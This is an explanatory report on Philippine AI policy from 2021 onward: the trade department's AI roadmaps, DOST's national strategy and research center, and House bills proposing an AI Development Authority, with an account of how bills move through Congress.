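# Philippine AI strategy roadmaps and AI bills in Congress, 2021 to 2025

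## How AI policy and law are made in the Philippines

The Philippines is a presidential republic with a Congress of two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives. Its AI policy has come from executive departments and legislators. Between 2021 and 2025, the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) published two national AI roadmaps, the Department of Science and Technology (DOST) drew up a separate national strategy, and members of Congress filed dozens of bills. Some officials and legislators wanted to build an AI industry before regulating it. Others wanted a single AI agency, or a law with rights, risk classes and penalties.

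Congress had not passed a general AI law as of November 2025, according to *Philippines Seeks To Find A Footing In AI Regulation* (2025), a round-up of the rules by the law firm SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan. The roadmaps and the strategy are plans that guide the government's own work, but they create no duty that a court could enforce against a company.

### The departments with a claim on AI

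DTI's claim rests on its general job of promoting industry, which President Corazon Aquino set out in *Executive Order No. 133* (1987). The order makes the department the government's main agency for trade, industry and investment, and commits the country to growth led by private business. The department's powers include drawing up long-term plans for industry sectors with companies and managing the transfer of industrial technology into the country. A roadmap for an AI industry fits fairly easily within those powers.

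Congress created the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) much later, through *Republic Act No. 10844* (2016), to plan, develop and promote the national ICT agenda and harmonize all national ICT plans. The act's definition of the sector includes call centers and other outsourcing firms. It also attaches several bodies to the department for policy coordination, including the National Privacy Commission, which keeps its own charter. But the act has DICT coordinate with DOST on research and with DTI on trade and investment, so some of the overlap between the three has been in the law since 2016.

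DOST is involved in AI through its research work. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. approved its National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH) on 20 May 2025, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*. In February 2026 the department launched a National AI Center for Research and Innovation. An announcement from its advanced technology institute, DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026), calls the center the country's "central institutional anchor" for AI research. DTI had launched its own Center for AI Research (CAIR) in 2024, so two departments now each have a national AI research center.

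The Department of Economy, Planning and Development (DEPDev) was the National Economic and Development Authority until April 2025, when the Congress of the Philippines reorganized it through *Republic Act No. 12145* (2025). It writes the national development plan, oversees the public investment program and monitors how other departments carry out both. The act also gives it an office for scenario planning. Its role in AI is to coordinate, and that role grew in November 2026, when Marcos made its secretary vice chair of a new National AI Council under Executive Order 131. The Executive Secretary, the President's chief aide, chairs the council, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026).

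*Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) criticizes the country's AI efforts as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. The legal texts support this criticism. The mandates of DTI, DICT and DEPDev each use the word "primary" for the agency's role in its own field, and AI falls within all three fields.

### How a bill becomes law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, though executive departments draft many of them and send them to Congress after the President's annual State of the Nation Address. According to the Senate of the Philippines' *Legislative Process*, members may file as many bills as they like. Sponsors sometimes file identical "companion" bills in both chambers so that both can work on the proposal at the same time. Each bill gets a number, and at first reading an official reads out the number, title and author's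 name before the bill goes to a committee. No vote is needed to get this far, so reaching committee is little indication of a bill's chances.

Committees decide what happens to most bills. Members hold hearings and may then approve a bill, amend it, reject it, rewrite it or combine it with others. If several bills cover the same subject, the committee often hands the drafting to a technical working group, where legislators' staff review the text with government agencies and outside experts. The result is usually a substitute bill, a single text that replaces the originals. The House had reached this stage with AI by 2026. About 60 people from agencies, regulators, companies, universities and civil society groups joined its deliberations on a draft AI Development and Regulation Act on 13 July, according to Philstar.com's report *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026).

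Once the committee reports a bill out, the full chamber takes it up for second reading, which includes the sponsor's speech, debate, amendments and a first vote. Third reading is a final roll-call vote with no further changes. In the Senate, members must have printed copies at least three days before third reading, unless the President certifies that a calamity or emergency makes immediate passage necessary. In that case, the third-reading vote may directly follow the second-reading vote.

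The bill then goes through the same stages in the other chamber. If the two chambers pass different versions, a bicameral conference committee, with members from each, works out a common text. Committee members are supposed to change only the points in dispute, but the Senate of the Philippines acknowledges that committee members have wide latitude in practice, so a provision that both chambers debated at length can still end up rather different. Both chambers must approve the committee's text.

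The bill finally goes to the President, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote. If the President does nothing, the bill becomes law after 30 days under a clause of the Constitution quoted in Nicolas and De Vega Law Offices' *How a Bill Becomes Law*.

The act that created DICT gives an idea of how long a bill takes when the chambers agree. The House passed its version on 9 October 2015, the Senate adopted that text on 15 December, and President Benigno Aquino III signed it on 23 May 2016. The process took more than seven months from the House vote to the signing, not counting committee work.

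### What happens when a Congress ends

Each Congress lasts three years. The 19th sat from July 2022 to June 2025, and the 20th runs from July 2025 to June 2028. Any bill that has not completed the legislative process by the end of a Congress lapses. To revive it, a member must refile it in the next Congress, where it receives a new number and starts again from first reading.

Just before the May 2025 midterm elections, the researcher Jose Miguelito Enriquez counted at least six AI bills in the House in *Philippine AI Governance*, a commentary for Fulcrum. This first wave of bills was still in committee, and he correctly expected that the sponsors would have to start over in the next Congress. One of the six was House Bill 7913, for an "AI Bill of Rights". In *From principles to practice*, Ferrer and Tupaz (2026) discuss two bills that revive the idea in the 20th Congress, House Bills 2827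 and 3195. A raw count of AI bills since 2021 therefore overstates the number of separate proposals, because the same one can appear under two or three bill numbers.

Even bills with presidential backing can move slowly. Enriquez cites two bills, one to lower the cost of internet service and one on digital government, that Marcos named as priorities as soon as he took office in June 2022. Both still took nearly all of the 19th Congress to pass. An AI bill with many rival versions and several interested departments would probably not move faster.

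### Statutes and executive orders

A statute, called a "Republic Act" in the Philippines, binds everyone. Congress can use one to create crimes, set penalties for private companies, or establish an agency with its own charter and a lasting claim on the budget. An executive order needs only the President's signature and binds the executive branch. The President can use one to set policy for departments and require them to join a common council, but not to create crimes or spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

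Executive orders can be made and undone quickly. In January 2026, Marcos used a single order to abolish the office of his special assistant for investment and economic affairs and move its functions to the Executive Secretary (Gita-Carlos, 2026). A later president could likewise abolish a council created only by executive order. Congress can also override executive orders. Republic Act No. 10844, for example, contains a standard clause repealing any executive order inconsistent with it.

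The executive orders of early 1987 are an exception because the new Constitution let President Aquino keep legislating until the first Congress met. *Executive Order No. 133*, DTI's basic charter, therefore has the force of a statute despite its name, unlike Executive Order 131 of 2026.

Marcos's single six-year term and the 20th Congress both end in June 2028. Any bill still unfinished then lapses automatically, while an executive order stays in place until a successor changes it.

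### Rules that already reach AI

Companies that use AI in the Philippines are already subject to many general laws. The most important is the Data Privacy Act of 2012, which covers automated processing of personal data. Firms that run automated data processing systems in the country must register them with the National Privacy Commission. The law firm SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan also cites the Civil Code and the Labor Code, which contain principles against discrimination and abuse of rights, and cybercrime and child-protection statutes that cover deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in sexual abuse material. Other statutes on innovation, startups and digital skills promote technology but don't regulate AI.

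The privacy commission's Advisory No. 2024-04 explains how existing data privacy law applies to AI systems that process personal data, including during training and testing. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it covers transparency, fairness, the legal grounds for using data and the rights of the people whose data is used.

In its guidelines on digital campaigning for the May 2025 elections, the Commission on Elections banned producing deepfakes for disinformation. Fulcrum reported that DICT was preparing a similar directive.

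The central bank has issued non-binding principles on how banks and other institutions it supervises should govern AI, in proportion to the risks. Banks also have guidance in a memorandum on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI, which recommends stronger basic defenses and plans for handling incidents.

All of these rules apply to AI only through another subject, such as personal data, bank supervision or election campaigns, so a case can easily be covered by none of them. Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, gives the example of a deepfake video of student interviews about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte, which a senator and a city mayor shared. It was the sort of political disinformation that worried the election commission, but the commission had written its guidelines for a campaign, not an impeachment. Enriquez worries instead that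 if each agency keeps writing its own rules without a statute or a presidential order behind them, the mandates will overlap and the people who must comply will find them hard to follow.

### Why jobs weigh so heavily

A large part of the AI debate in the Philippines concerns workers in the outsourcing industry, which serves foreign clients. The industry employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and contributed 7.4% of GDP, according to figures Ferrer cites. Its main work is customer service, data entry and basic financial processing, which AI systems can increasingly do.

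Estimates of the damage vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Ferrer cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 89% of outsourcing jobs face a high risk of automation. This measures exposure, based on the kind of tasks people do, and a highly exposed job can survive for years. Fulcrum estimates losses of up to 300,000 jobs, or roughly 15% of the industry. That percentage implies a workforce of about 2 million, but 300,000 jobs would be about 19% of the 2023 workforce of 1.57 million. Neither estimate is a firm forecast, but losing even 15% of its jobs would seriously hurt the industry.

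Enriquez is also concerned that if new AI work arrives, Filipinos could end up with the mechanical parts of training other countries' systems.

The jobs argument can support both public spending on skills and a domestic AI industry, so that workers can find other jobs, and legal limits on replacing them. Business leaders have pressed for the former. On 5 August 2026, at a meeting on education, jobs and digital infrastructure, the Private Sector Advisory Council, a group that advises the President, recommended a national AI task force (Esguerra, 2026, *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*). SyCip Salazar Hernandez & Gatmaitan expects any general AI law to take a protective approach, perhaps close to the European Union's AI Act, with a focus on employment.

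### Chronology

- 5 May 2021: launch of DTI's first AI roadmap
- July 2022: opening of the 19th Congress
- 3 July 2024: launch of DTI's second roadmap (NAISR 2.0) and of CAIR
- 10 April 2025: Republic Act No. 12145, creating DEPDev
- 20 May 2025: presidential approval of NAIS-PH
- July 2025: opening of the 20th Congress
- 26 February 2026: launch of DOST's national AI research center
- 13 July 2026: House deliberations on the draft AI Development and Regulation Act
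- 5 August 2026: Private Sector Advisory Council's proposal for an AI task force
- 12 November 2026: signing of Executive Order 131

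## The case for building an AI industry first: the trade department's roadmaps

DTI treats AI mainly as an industrial opportunity. It argues that companies that adopt AI will produce more at lower cost, which will raise national output. It expects a research center and more skilled workers to then attract foreign technology companies, which would bring investment and better-paid jobs.

In a speech at the online launch of the first roadmap on 5 May 2021, published by DTI, Ramon Lopez, trade secretary under President Rodrigo Duterte, said the country could process data and sell AI services to the world. He said this could be its next big service industry after outsourcing. Trade undersecretary Rafaelita Aldaba said in a DTI release (2021) that a national research center would help attract AI research by Google, Facebook and Amazon.

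The case for government help rests on the needs of small firms. According to DTI's *National AI Strategy Roadmap* (2021), micro, small and medium enterprises make up 99% of Philippine businesses and employ over 73% of the workforce, and many can't afford computing power or data specialists. Philippine investment in AI was also low, at less than one US cent per person in 2019, compared with 37 cents in Thailand and 23 cents in Malaysia.

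Lopez told people who feared mass unemployment to see AI as an opportunity, since it would create newer and better-paid jobs. The roadmap, however, cites a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over 48% of the work Filipinos do, equivalent to 18.2 million jobs. The largest share, 6 million, is in agriculture and related sectors. Few farm workers could move straight into data analysis, so DTI's argument depends heavily on retraining.

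The case also depends on foreign companies choosing the Philippines over its rivals. The Manila Bulletin editorial *Leveling up to AI* (2021) praised DTI's enthusiasm but pointed out that India, a competitor in outsourcing, was already the world's fourth-largest producer of AI research papers. US investors had also put $858 million into Indian AI companies.

### The economic forecasts

Lopez's main figure was a 12% increase in Philippine GDP by 2030, worth US$92 billion. It came from the consulting firm Kearney, which published a study of Southeast Asia with the Singaporean investor EDBI in October 2020. In its announcement, EDBI (2020) forecast a gain of 10 to 18% for the region if countries carried out AI projects with "razor-sharp execution" and overcame five obstacles, including a shortage of talent. DTI's roadmap also includes the condition that "favorable actions are taken", but Lopez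 omitted this condition from his speech.

If the 12% refers to GDP in 2030, the US$92 billion forecast implies an economy of about US$770 billion that year. The roadmap puts GDP at about US$370 billion when it was written, so the forecast would also depend on the economy roughly doubling in a decade.

Officials cited a different figure for the second roadmap in 2024. In *Message of Support*, Arsenio Balisacan (2024), then head of the planning agency NEDA (now DEPDev), said the country could gain P2.6 trillion a year if businesses adopted AI, but he did not say who had made the estimate. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Philippines unveils enhanced national AI strategy and research ambitions* repeats the figure as US$44.5 billion and does not give a source either.

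Two studies for Google give similar or lower figures. Access Partnership's *Growing the Philippines' AI opportunity with Google* estimates P2.8 trillion in benefits to businesses in 2030 if they adopt AI. A later study by the London research agency Public First estimates gains of up to P1.8 trillion, or about US$31 billion, according to InsiderPH's *AI adoption in PH could unlock ₱1.8 trillion in economic gains*. Public First's estimate is about a third of the Kearney figure, though the studies measure somewhat different things.

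Google sells AI products, so it has an interest in high forecasts. But the main weakness of these forecasts as support for the roadmaps is that they estimate what widespread adoption could be worth, not how much adoption a government plan or research center would cause.

### The 2021 roadmap

Lopez credited two data scientists at the Asian Institute of Management, Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara, with the research behind the roadmap and helping to put it together. The roadmap has four dimensions: digitization and infrastructure, research and development (R&D), workforce development, and regulation. These cover seven broad goals, called "strategic imperatives", and 42 tasks, each assigned to one or more agencies.

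Some tasks are specific enough to check. Task 3 calls for DICT and DTI to raise internet speeds in economic zones to the global average, which was then about 40 megabits per second for mobile and 90 for fixed lines. The national averages in October 2020 were about 18 and 27. Task 39 calls for DTI, NEDA and the technical skills agency to identify jobs vulnerable to automation and the skills workers in those jobs would need. Other tasks are too general for anyone to tell when they are finished. Task 10, for example, encourages data analysis across business and government.

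Only three of the 42 tasks fall under regulation. Two are about letting businesses compete freely and making it easier to launch products. The third is to set up a committee of academics, human rights lawyers, ethicists and industry experts to limit the misuse of data and algorithms. The roadmap recommends the European Union's principles for trustworthy AI as a starting point, but it gives the committee no power to fine companies or stop projects.

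The centerpiece is task 27, a National Center for AI Research (N-CAIR). It would employ full-time scientists, run a shared data center and a low-cost computing service for researchers and small firms, and take on consulting work for companies. Monterola said private companies would run it, as Jenina Ibañez (2021) reported in BusinessWorld. The center's first priorities would be farming and aquaculture, transport and cities, manufacturing, healthcare, and disaster management. Rey Untal, head of the outsourcing industry's association, hoped it would help create more advanced work for the sector.

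The roadmap also calls for an AI council of officials, business people and academics to oversee the work. It suggests spending an extra US$0.8 billion (about P38.5 billion) a year on R&D of all kinds, which would double the total to 0.4% of GDP.

### The second roadmap, NAISR 2.0

Trade Secretary Alfredo Pascual launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0) and the research center CAIR on 3 July 2024. According to DTI (2024), the Asian Development Bank supported both projects, and the Tatak Pinoy ("Proudly Filipino") Act, Republic Act No. 11981, provided their mandate. The act gave DTI a legal basis and a budget line, which the first roadmap had lacked.

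ChatGPT was released between the two roadmaps, and NAISR 2.0 covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Balisacan thought the technology could cut production costs and help the country's creative and software industries. The new roadmap also adds responsible governance to the five objectives of 2021 and renames the "Regulation" dimension "AI Governance and Ethics", according to the OECD's AI policy database entry *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026). The seven imperatives are almost unchanged, but the number of tasks falls from 42 to 30.

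| Dimension | 2021 roadmap | NAISR 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Digitization and infrastructure | 12 tasks, including faster internet, open government data, a national data center and a research cloud | Keeps the goals of better connectivity and access to data |
| Research and development | 15 tasks, including a research center led by private companies; R&D spending of 0.4% of GDP | A research center run by DTI; generative AI; funding for AI startups; R&D spending of 1% of GDP |
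| Workforce | 12 tasks, including data science in secondary schools and a study of jobs at risk | Data literacy at all levels of education; incentives for retraining |
| Regulation, later AI governance and ethics | 3 tasks: two to help businesses compete and launch products, one to create an ethics committee | A governance framework drawn up with the privacy, intellectual property and competition agencies; an ethics committee that would also oversee compliance |

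The ethics committee that DTI proposed in 2021 was meant to minimize abuse. In 2024 DTI proposed it again, this time to oversee how people use AI, ensure compliance and give regulatory guidance. But a roadmap can't give a committee authority over private companies, and the repeated proposal suggests that nobody had set the committee up in the previous three years.

DTI also raised the target for R&D spending to 1% of GDP, the level UNESCO recommends. It put R&D spending at 0.30% of GDP in 2024, still below the 0.4% that the first roadmap had suggested as an initial step.

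### What became of the research center

CAIR opened three years after the first roadmap, as a government unit in DTI's offices in Makati. Legara became its chief AI and data officer, with Sebastian Ibañez as her deputy and four other named data scientists. The team was close in size to the six or seven data scientists planned for Manila, as reported in Manila Bulletin's *Tatak Pinoy AI center to open in June*, but the center was far smaller than the national hub in the 2021 roadmap.

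Reports of CAIR's budget conflict. Pascual put it at P70 million for two years, according to the Philippine News Agency (2024). Before the opening, Aldaba told the Manila Bulletin that CAIR would get around P75 million of the P350 million for Tatak Pinoy programs. ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research* reports P350.5 million for CAIR alone, but it also quotes Pascual as saying the center's initial funds would come from "part of the allocation", so the larger figure is probably the whole Tatak Pinoy budget. At P35 million a year, CAIR would have received less than a thousandth of the extra R&D money that the 2021 roadmap suggested.

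Pascual wanted CAIR to earn its own income from research contracts. He planned two projects for the government and two for companies by the end of 2024, and expected the first revenue that year. He left office on 31 July, four weeks after the launch, and the center did not stay at DTI for long.

On 20 February 2025 the Department of Education (DepEd) relaunched the Center for AI Research as the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR). Education Secretary Sonny Angara told reporters that the center seemed to be "no longer a priority" and that DepEd could use it (Chi, *'This is the future'*, 2025). Cristina Roque, Pascual's successor at DTI, later gave Angara ten high-powered laptops for the center. She said that "research does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise (Malaya, *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research*, 2025).

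DepEd (2025) described the move as a continuation of CAIR's work, and the staff did continue projects they had begun at DTI, such as using images to detect malnutrition in children. But DTI had wanted a center that would make companies more competitive. The deputy chief's slides, *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* (Ibañez, 2025), still give industrial competitiveness and attracting multinationals as aims, but all seven projects they list are about schools.

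Some of these tools are in use. By September 2025 the center had handed over the first phase of a system that maps schools' needs for donors, and a generative AI tool that answers staff questions about education data. The malnutrition screening tool was being tested in Metro Manila schools, and a dashboard of natural hazards was still a prototype, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025). Angara saw a "marked improvement" in the department's data that December but said there was "still a long way to go", according to The Post's *AI Brings 'Marked Improvement' in Education Data* (2025). He was judging a project he had adopted himself. None of these accounts mentions a paid contract with a company, so there is no sign that Pascual's plan for a self-funding center made progress.

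### Results for the other tasks

The research center is the clearest example of a task that DTI completed, though the center differed from the plan and was soon transferred. Progress on the other tasks is much harder to establish, because neither DTI's account of the 2024 launch nor the OECD's entry on the new roadmap gives the number of the 42 tasks that agencies had finished.

The first roadmap set measurable goals. The Philippines ranked 50th in the Global Innovation Index in 2020, and the plan was to reach the top 30 within five years. Another goal was to attract at least five leading companies in technology, manufacturing or agriculture by 2023. DTI reported on neither goal when it launched NAISR 2.0, although the 2023 deadline had passed. Even good results would be hard to credit to the roadmap, because taxes, wages and electricity prices also affect where companies invest.

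The second roadmap describes many of the same barriers as the first, including too few local examples of AI in use, a lack of skilled people and computing power, and unclear law. This overlap doesn't suggest rapid progress, but it is weak evidence because three years is a short time to fix such problems.

### DOST's strategy and its own center

DOST proposed NAIS-PH on 30 April 2025, three weeks before Marcos approved it. Its five strategies run from 2024 to 2028 and cover infrastructure, workforce, innovation, ethics and policy, and deployment. Much of this repeats the DTI roadmaps, but the plans for public computing and regional services are newer. DOST (2025) planned a 26-fold increase in high-performance computing power by 2028 and an "AI Hub" to match local industries with suitable AI tools.

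DTI is one of eight agencies responsible for the strategy. DOST did not say whether NAIS-PH replaces NAISR 2.0, and Ibañez's slides from June 2025, after President Marcos approved NAIS-PH, present the two side by side. NAIS-PH probably has more influence, since it has Marcos's approval and DOST has a working research center to support it.

That center, the National AI Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI), opened in February 2026 and is meant to provide AI research and shared computing for the whole country, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd promotes safe, responsible AI in Philippine schools with NAICRI launch* (2026). DTI had planned a similar role for N-CAIR in 2021. DOST already had tools running, including a weather forecasting model that DOST-ASTI says it deployed in 2024.

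The names are easy to mix up:

- **NAISR 2.0** is DTI's roadmap of 2024. Some sources call it NAIS-PH 2.0, although it is older than NAIS-PH and comes from a different department.
- **NAIS-PH** is DOST's strategy of 2025.
- **N-CAIR** is the center that DTI planned in 2021, **CAIR** is the one it opened in 2024, and **E-CAIR** is the name of CAIR since its move to DepEd.
- **NAICRI** is DOST's center, a separate organization.

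DOST Secretary Renato Solidum said NAICRI would keep the country's AI capability from depending on "a single program, a single budget cycle, or a single administration", according to Inquirer's *AI, data-driven governance lead discussions at DOST ASTICON 2026* (2026). CAIR had this problem when it lost its place at DTI within eight months, without a change of president. But DOST set up NAICRI under one of its own programs, according to DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program* (2026), so a future secretary might neglect it too. Some bills in Congress would give a national research center a firmer legal basis.

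### Objections: weak safeguards and duplicated work

Critics object that the industry-first approach encourages people to use AI before there are binding rules. Participants at a civil-society forum in February 2026 called the Philippines a "high-usage, low-readiness" country, where 86% of knowledge workers already use AI, according to Manila Bulletin's *A roadmap to transform the country* (2026). They warned of "shadow AI", or unregulated experiments that put citizens at risk. The 86% figure is also a reason to doubt DTI's priorities, since the government may not need to do much to promote basic adoption if most office workers already use AI. However, using a chatbot at work is a much smaller change than reorganizing a factory's production around AI.

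DTI never opposed regulation in principle. The 2021 roadmap lists legal uncertainty among the barriers to adoption and argues that clear rules would both protect rights and encourage companies to innovate. The argument is reasonable, but the three regulation tasks seem rather limited in light of it. The roadmap includes no task to draft a bill for Congress, which DTI could have done.

Another possible reply is in Balisacan's speech. He said that limited capacity in public institutions impedes oversight of AI, and promised NEDA's help in developing legal and regulatory frameworks. A strict law would achieve little if no agency had the staff to enforce it, but that is a better argument for hiring and training regulators than for leaving companies without duties in the meantime.

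DepEd has gone further than DTI in regulating AI within its own field. Its guidelines for schools prohibit social scoring, manipulative chatbots for minors and systems that infer emotions from biometric data. They also require a register of AI systems and a privacy assessment before a school uses one, the Manila Bulletin reports. Similar rules from other departments would regulate more uses of AI without waiting for Congress, but they would not cover most private companies.

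Officials largely agree with the critics about duplication. *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (Uy, Libre and colleagues, 2025), written by NEDA staff, lists "fragmented governance frameworks" among the barriers to benefiting from AI. Franz de Leon, who heads DOST's advanced technology institute, said that AI projects had too often remained "siloed" and dependent on temporary funding or particular teams. In 2024, Pascual proposed a "whole-of-nation approach" to break down such silos.

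NAISR 2.0 divides the work among so many lead agencies that no single department has to answer for a missed target. In Ibañez's slides, DICT is among the lead agencies for six of the seven imperatives, and DTI and DOST for five each.

The research centers overlap less than their names suggest, now that E-CAIR works on schools and NAICRI covers the whole country. The larger gap is in help for small businesses, which was DTI's original reason for government involvement. With CAIR gone from DTI, much of that work now falls to DOST's regional offices and its planned AI Hub.

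## The case for an AI Development Authority, and the council created by executive order

On 1 March 2023, Representative Robert Ace Barbers of Surigao del Norte filed House Bill 7396 to create an Artificial Intelligence Development Authority (AIDA), a "superbody" that would both promote and regulate AI. Barbers chaired the House Committee on Dangerous Drugs, and much of his argument was about crime. He said some people would inevitably use AI for evil ends, so the country needed a "watchdog", according to Manila Bulletin's *Barbers bats for creation of AI agency* (2023). By 2025 he was warning of foreign propagandists, lobbyists, bandits and terrorist groups, according to *Barbers pushes for AI-regulating gov’t agency*.

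He also argued that other countries were moving faster. Journal News' *'Superbody' to promote AI in PH proposed* reports that he cited laws or executive orders in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. In July 2023, he pointed to a worldwide rush to draft rules (Andrade, 2023, *Lawmaker seeks to regulate use of AI technologies*). But these examples only weakly support creating a single agency, since Singapore, for instance, has relied on executive action and blueprints from existing agencies, according to Fulcrum.

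He made a better argument in October 2024, when he said that DOST, the University of the Philippines and DepEd had each written AI policies or were working on them, but that no national agency regulated AI systematically (Andrade, 2024, *Lawmaker seeks AI ‘super regulator’*). That was a fair description, but a new agency would add to the overlap unless Congress also narrowed the mandates of the old ones. The 2025 version of the bill doesn't say which powers DTI, DICT or DOST would give up.

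### What House Bill 7396 would have done

The 2025 version is House Bill 73, *An Act Promoting the Development and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (House of Representatives of the Philippines, 2025). It has the same definition of AI and plan for AIDA as the 2023 bill, and it includes many details that news reports on the earlier bill left out.

House Bill 7396 would have been the first Philippine law to define AI expressly, according to The Manila Times (2024). It defined AI as the ability of machines or software "designed to perform tasks that simulate human intelligence", such as reasoning, learning and solving problems. This definition is very broad and would probably cover a chess program from the 1990s as well as a large language model.

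AIDA would come under the Office of the President and have a board of trustees. House Bill 73 gives the board five permanent members: the head of DOST's ICT office as chair, the head of DICT's industry development bureau as vice chair, the head of the National Computer Center, and one expert each from business and academia. But Republic Act No. 10844, which created DICT in 2016, abolished both the DOST office and the computer center, so the board would have no chair unless Congress corrected the text.

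Another seven agencies would sit on the board ex officio. Four deal with crime, intelligence or defense: the justice department's cybercrime office, the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency, the military's cyber command and the police anti-cybercrime group. Their inclusion fits Barbers's concern with criminals. The other three are the privacy, telecommunications and securities commissions. Neither DTI nor the labor department has a named seat, although the bill allows for other offices.

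The board would normally meet every week. An executive director with at least seven years of experience in information technology would run the agency day to day. The President would appoint the director on the board's recommendation.

AIDA would write a national AI strategy, including requirements for impact assessments and for transparency in automated decisions. It would set ethical standards and investigate and penalize violations. It would write security standards to protect AI systems from hacking, handle complaints from the public, and report regularly on the effects of AI, except where national security is at stake.

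Developers and deployers of AI would have to register with AIDA and follow its rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act of the Philippines (HB7396)* therefore classes the 2023 bill as an operating license requirement. House Bill 73 makes no exception for small firms or harmless uses. It defines a developer as any person who designs or tests an AI system, which would include a student with a class project. It does not define a deployer, so a shop with a customer service chatbot couldn't tell from the bill whether it had to register.

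AIDA would also fund research, encourage companies and government offices to adopt AI, train workers and reward developers who behave ethically. The same agency would both promote the industry and license it, and a regulator that wants its industry to grow may be reluctant to punish companies in it. House Bill 73 says the government "shall allocate funds" for AIDA but doesn't name a sum.

House Bill 73 refers to the penalties in existing laws and adds unspecified administrative penalties for failing to register. It would punish violations of "AI ethics principles" but does not list the principles, so companies would have to wait for AIDA to write them.

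Later rules were to settle most of what a company would need to know, such as who needs a license, what an impact assessment must contain and how large the fines are. The Manila Times similarly objected that the 2023 bill had no specific provisions to put AI regulation into operation. It was also unclear who had to assess risks. Barbers said organizations would have to assess their own systems before using them, but Cruz wrote in *Bill seeks development, regulation of AI technology* that AIDA would do this. In House Bill 73, the duty on organizations appears in the explanatory note but not in the sections that would become law.

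One reason to leave details to an agency is that it can usually revise its rules faster than Congress can amend a statute. But House Bill 73 sets no deadline for the rules and would take effect 15 days after publication, so companies could be required to register before there were rules on how to do it.

### From the 2024 hearing to the end of the 19th Congress

House leaders first referred the bill to the Committee on Science and Technology. It received the most support at a May 2024 hearing of the Committee on Information and Communications Technology. Representatives of DICT, DepEd and the justice, agriculture and local government departments all agreed with its provisions, according to ABS-CBN's *Govt agencies back creation of body to develop, regulate AI*.

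Some supporters had reservations. DICT undersecretary David Almirol said his department would need more money for AI because it had lost its emerging technologies division for lack of funds. A new agency with no stated budget could face the same problem. DOST wanted the committee to align the AI bills with existing laws on data privacy, cybercrime and consumer protection.

Monchito Ibrahim of the Alliance of Tech Innovators for the Nation, an industry group, made the clearest objection. He thought it was too early for a new agency and proposed strengthening DICT, which he said had no regulatory power. He also wanted a national program to retrain workers. Dominic Ligot, founder of Data Ethics PH, took no side on the agency but asked Congress to act fast because criminals were already using AI and the police were not equipped to respond.

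The committee agreed to form a technical working group to harmonize all the AI bills. Barbers renewed his push that October, but the bill never left committee and lapsed when the 19th Congress ended in June 2025. Barbers, who was leaving the House, urged members of the next Congress to revive it.

House Bill 7396 was one of many AI bills. Others in the House included House Bill 7913, the "AI Bill of Rights", and House Bill 10944 of 18 September 2024, which would have created a Philippine Artificial Intelligence Board, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Act (HB 10944)*.

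Published counts of the bills differ. BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation* reported "at least 16" bills for an AI regulatory framework in the ICT committee in early 2025. Fulcrum reported "at least six" in the whole House at about the same time. Both figures are minimums, so they are compatible. Fulcrum may have counted only bills mainly about AI, but neither source lists the bills it counted. Sixteen is the more useful figure for the committee's workload, though several of the bills may have largely overlapped.

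### House Bills 73 and 9582

Bernadette Barbers, who represents Robert Ace Barbers's old district, filed House Bill 73 on 30 June 2025, and it has been pending since 29 July. It seems to differ very little from the 2023 bill. Its explanatory note corrects "rapid phase" to "rapid pace", but the bill does not address the main criticisms from the 2024 hearing. It still specifies no budget and creates a new agency instead of strengthening DICT.

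House Bill 9582 keeps the name AIDA but would attach the authority to DOST instead of placing it under the Office of the President. It would also set stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems and prohibit certain practices, according to Morrison Foerster, whose guide names no sponsor. A member must have filed the bill by 18 June 2026, because the House numbers its bills in order and Orcullo (2026) reported on House Bill 9825 that day in *House bill seeks tighter online access rules for minors*.

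Representative Brian Poe had proposed something similar in July 2025. His Philippine Artificial Intelligence Governance Act would also put AIDA under DOST and divide AI uses into four levels of risk, according to *Brian Poe introduces innovative AI governance bill* (2025). It would ban social scoring and indiscriminate facial recognition, strictly regulate police uses, require transparency from customer service chatbots, and leave minimal-risk uses largely alone. Companies could test new systems in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial under official supervision, before releasing them more widely.

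These risk levels fix much of what was wrong with House Bill 7396. A company could tell from the statute roughly how strict its duties would be, and AIDA could concentrate on the systems most likely to cause harm. The move to DOST is harder to judge. DOST has technical staff and a research center, which a new agency would need years to build. But it also runs its own AI programs, so AIDA might have to regulate the department it belongs to.

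House members are considering House Bill 9582 as part of a substitute bill that merges 26 bills, according to The Manila Times (2026). Alternatives to AIDA in the House include the *Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act*, which would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, and the *AI Regulation Act* (2025), which would set up a bureau inside DICT.

### The case for coordination first

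In a February 2025 report from the House's Congressional Policy and Budget Research Department, Ephraim Valenzuela urged Marcos to issue an executive order as an interim framework until Congress passed a law. The order would create a council to coordinate the agencies' separate AI agendas. Valenzuela thought DOST might be the best department to lead it, because it already had the job of coordinating the government's work in science and technology, BusinessWorld reported.

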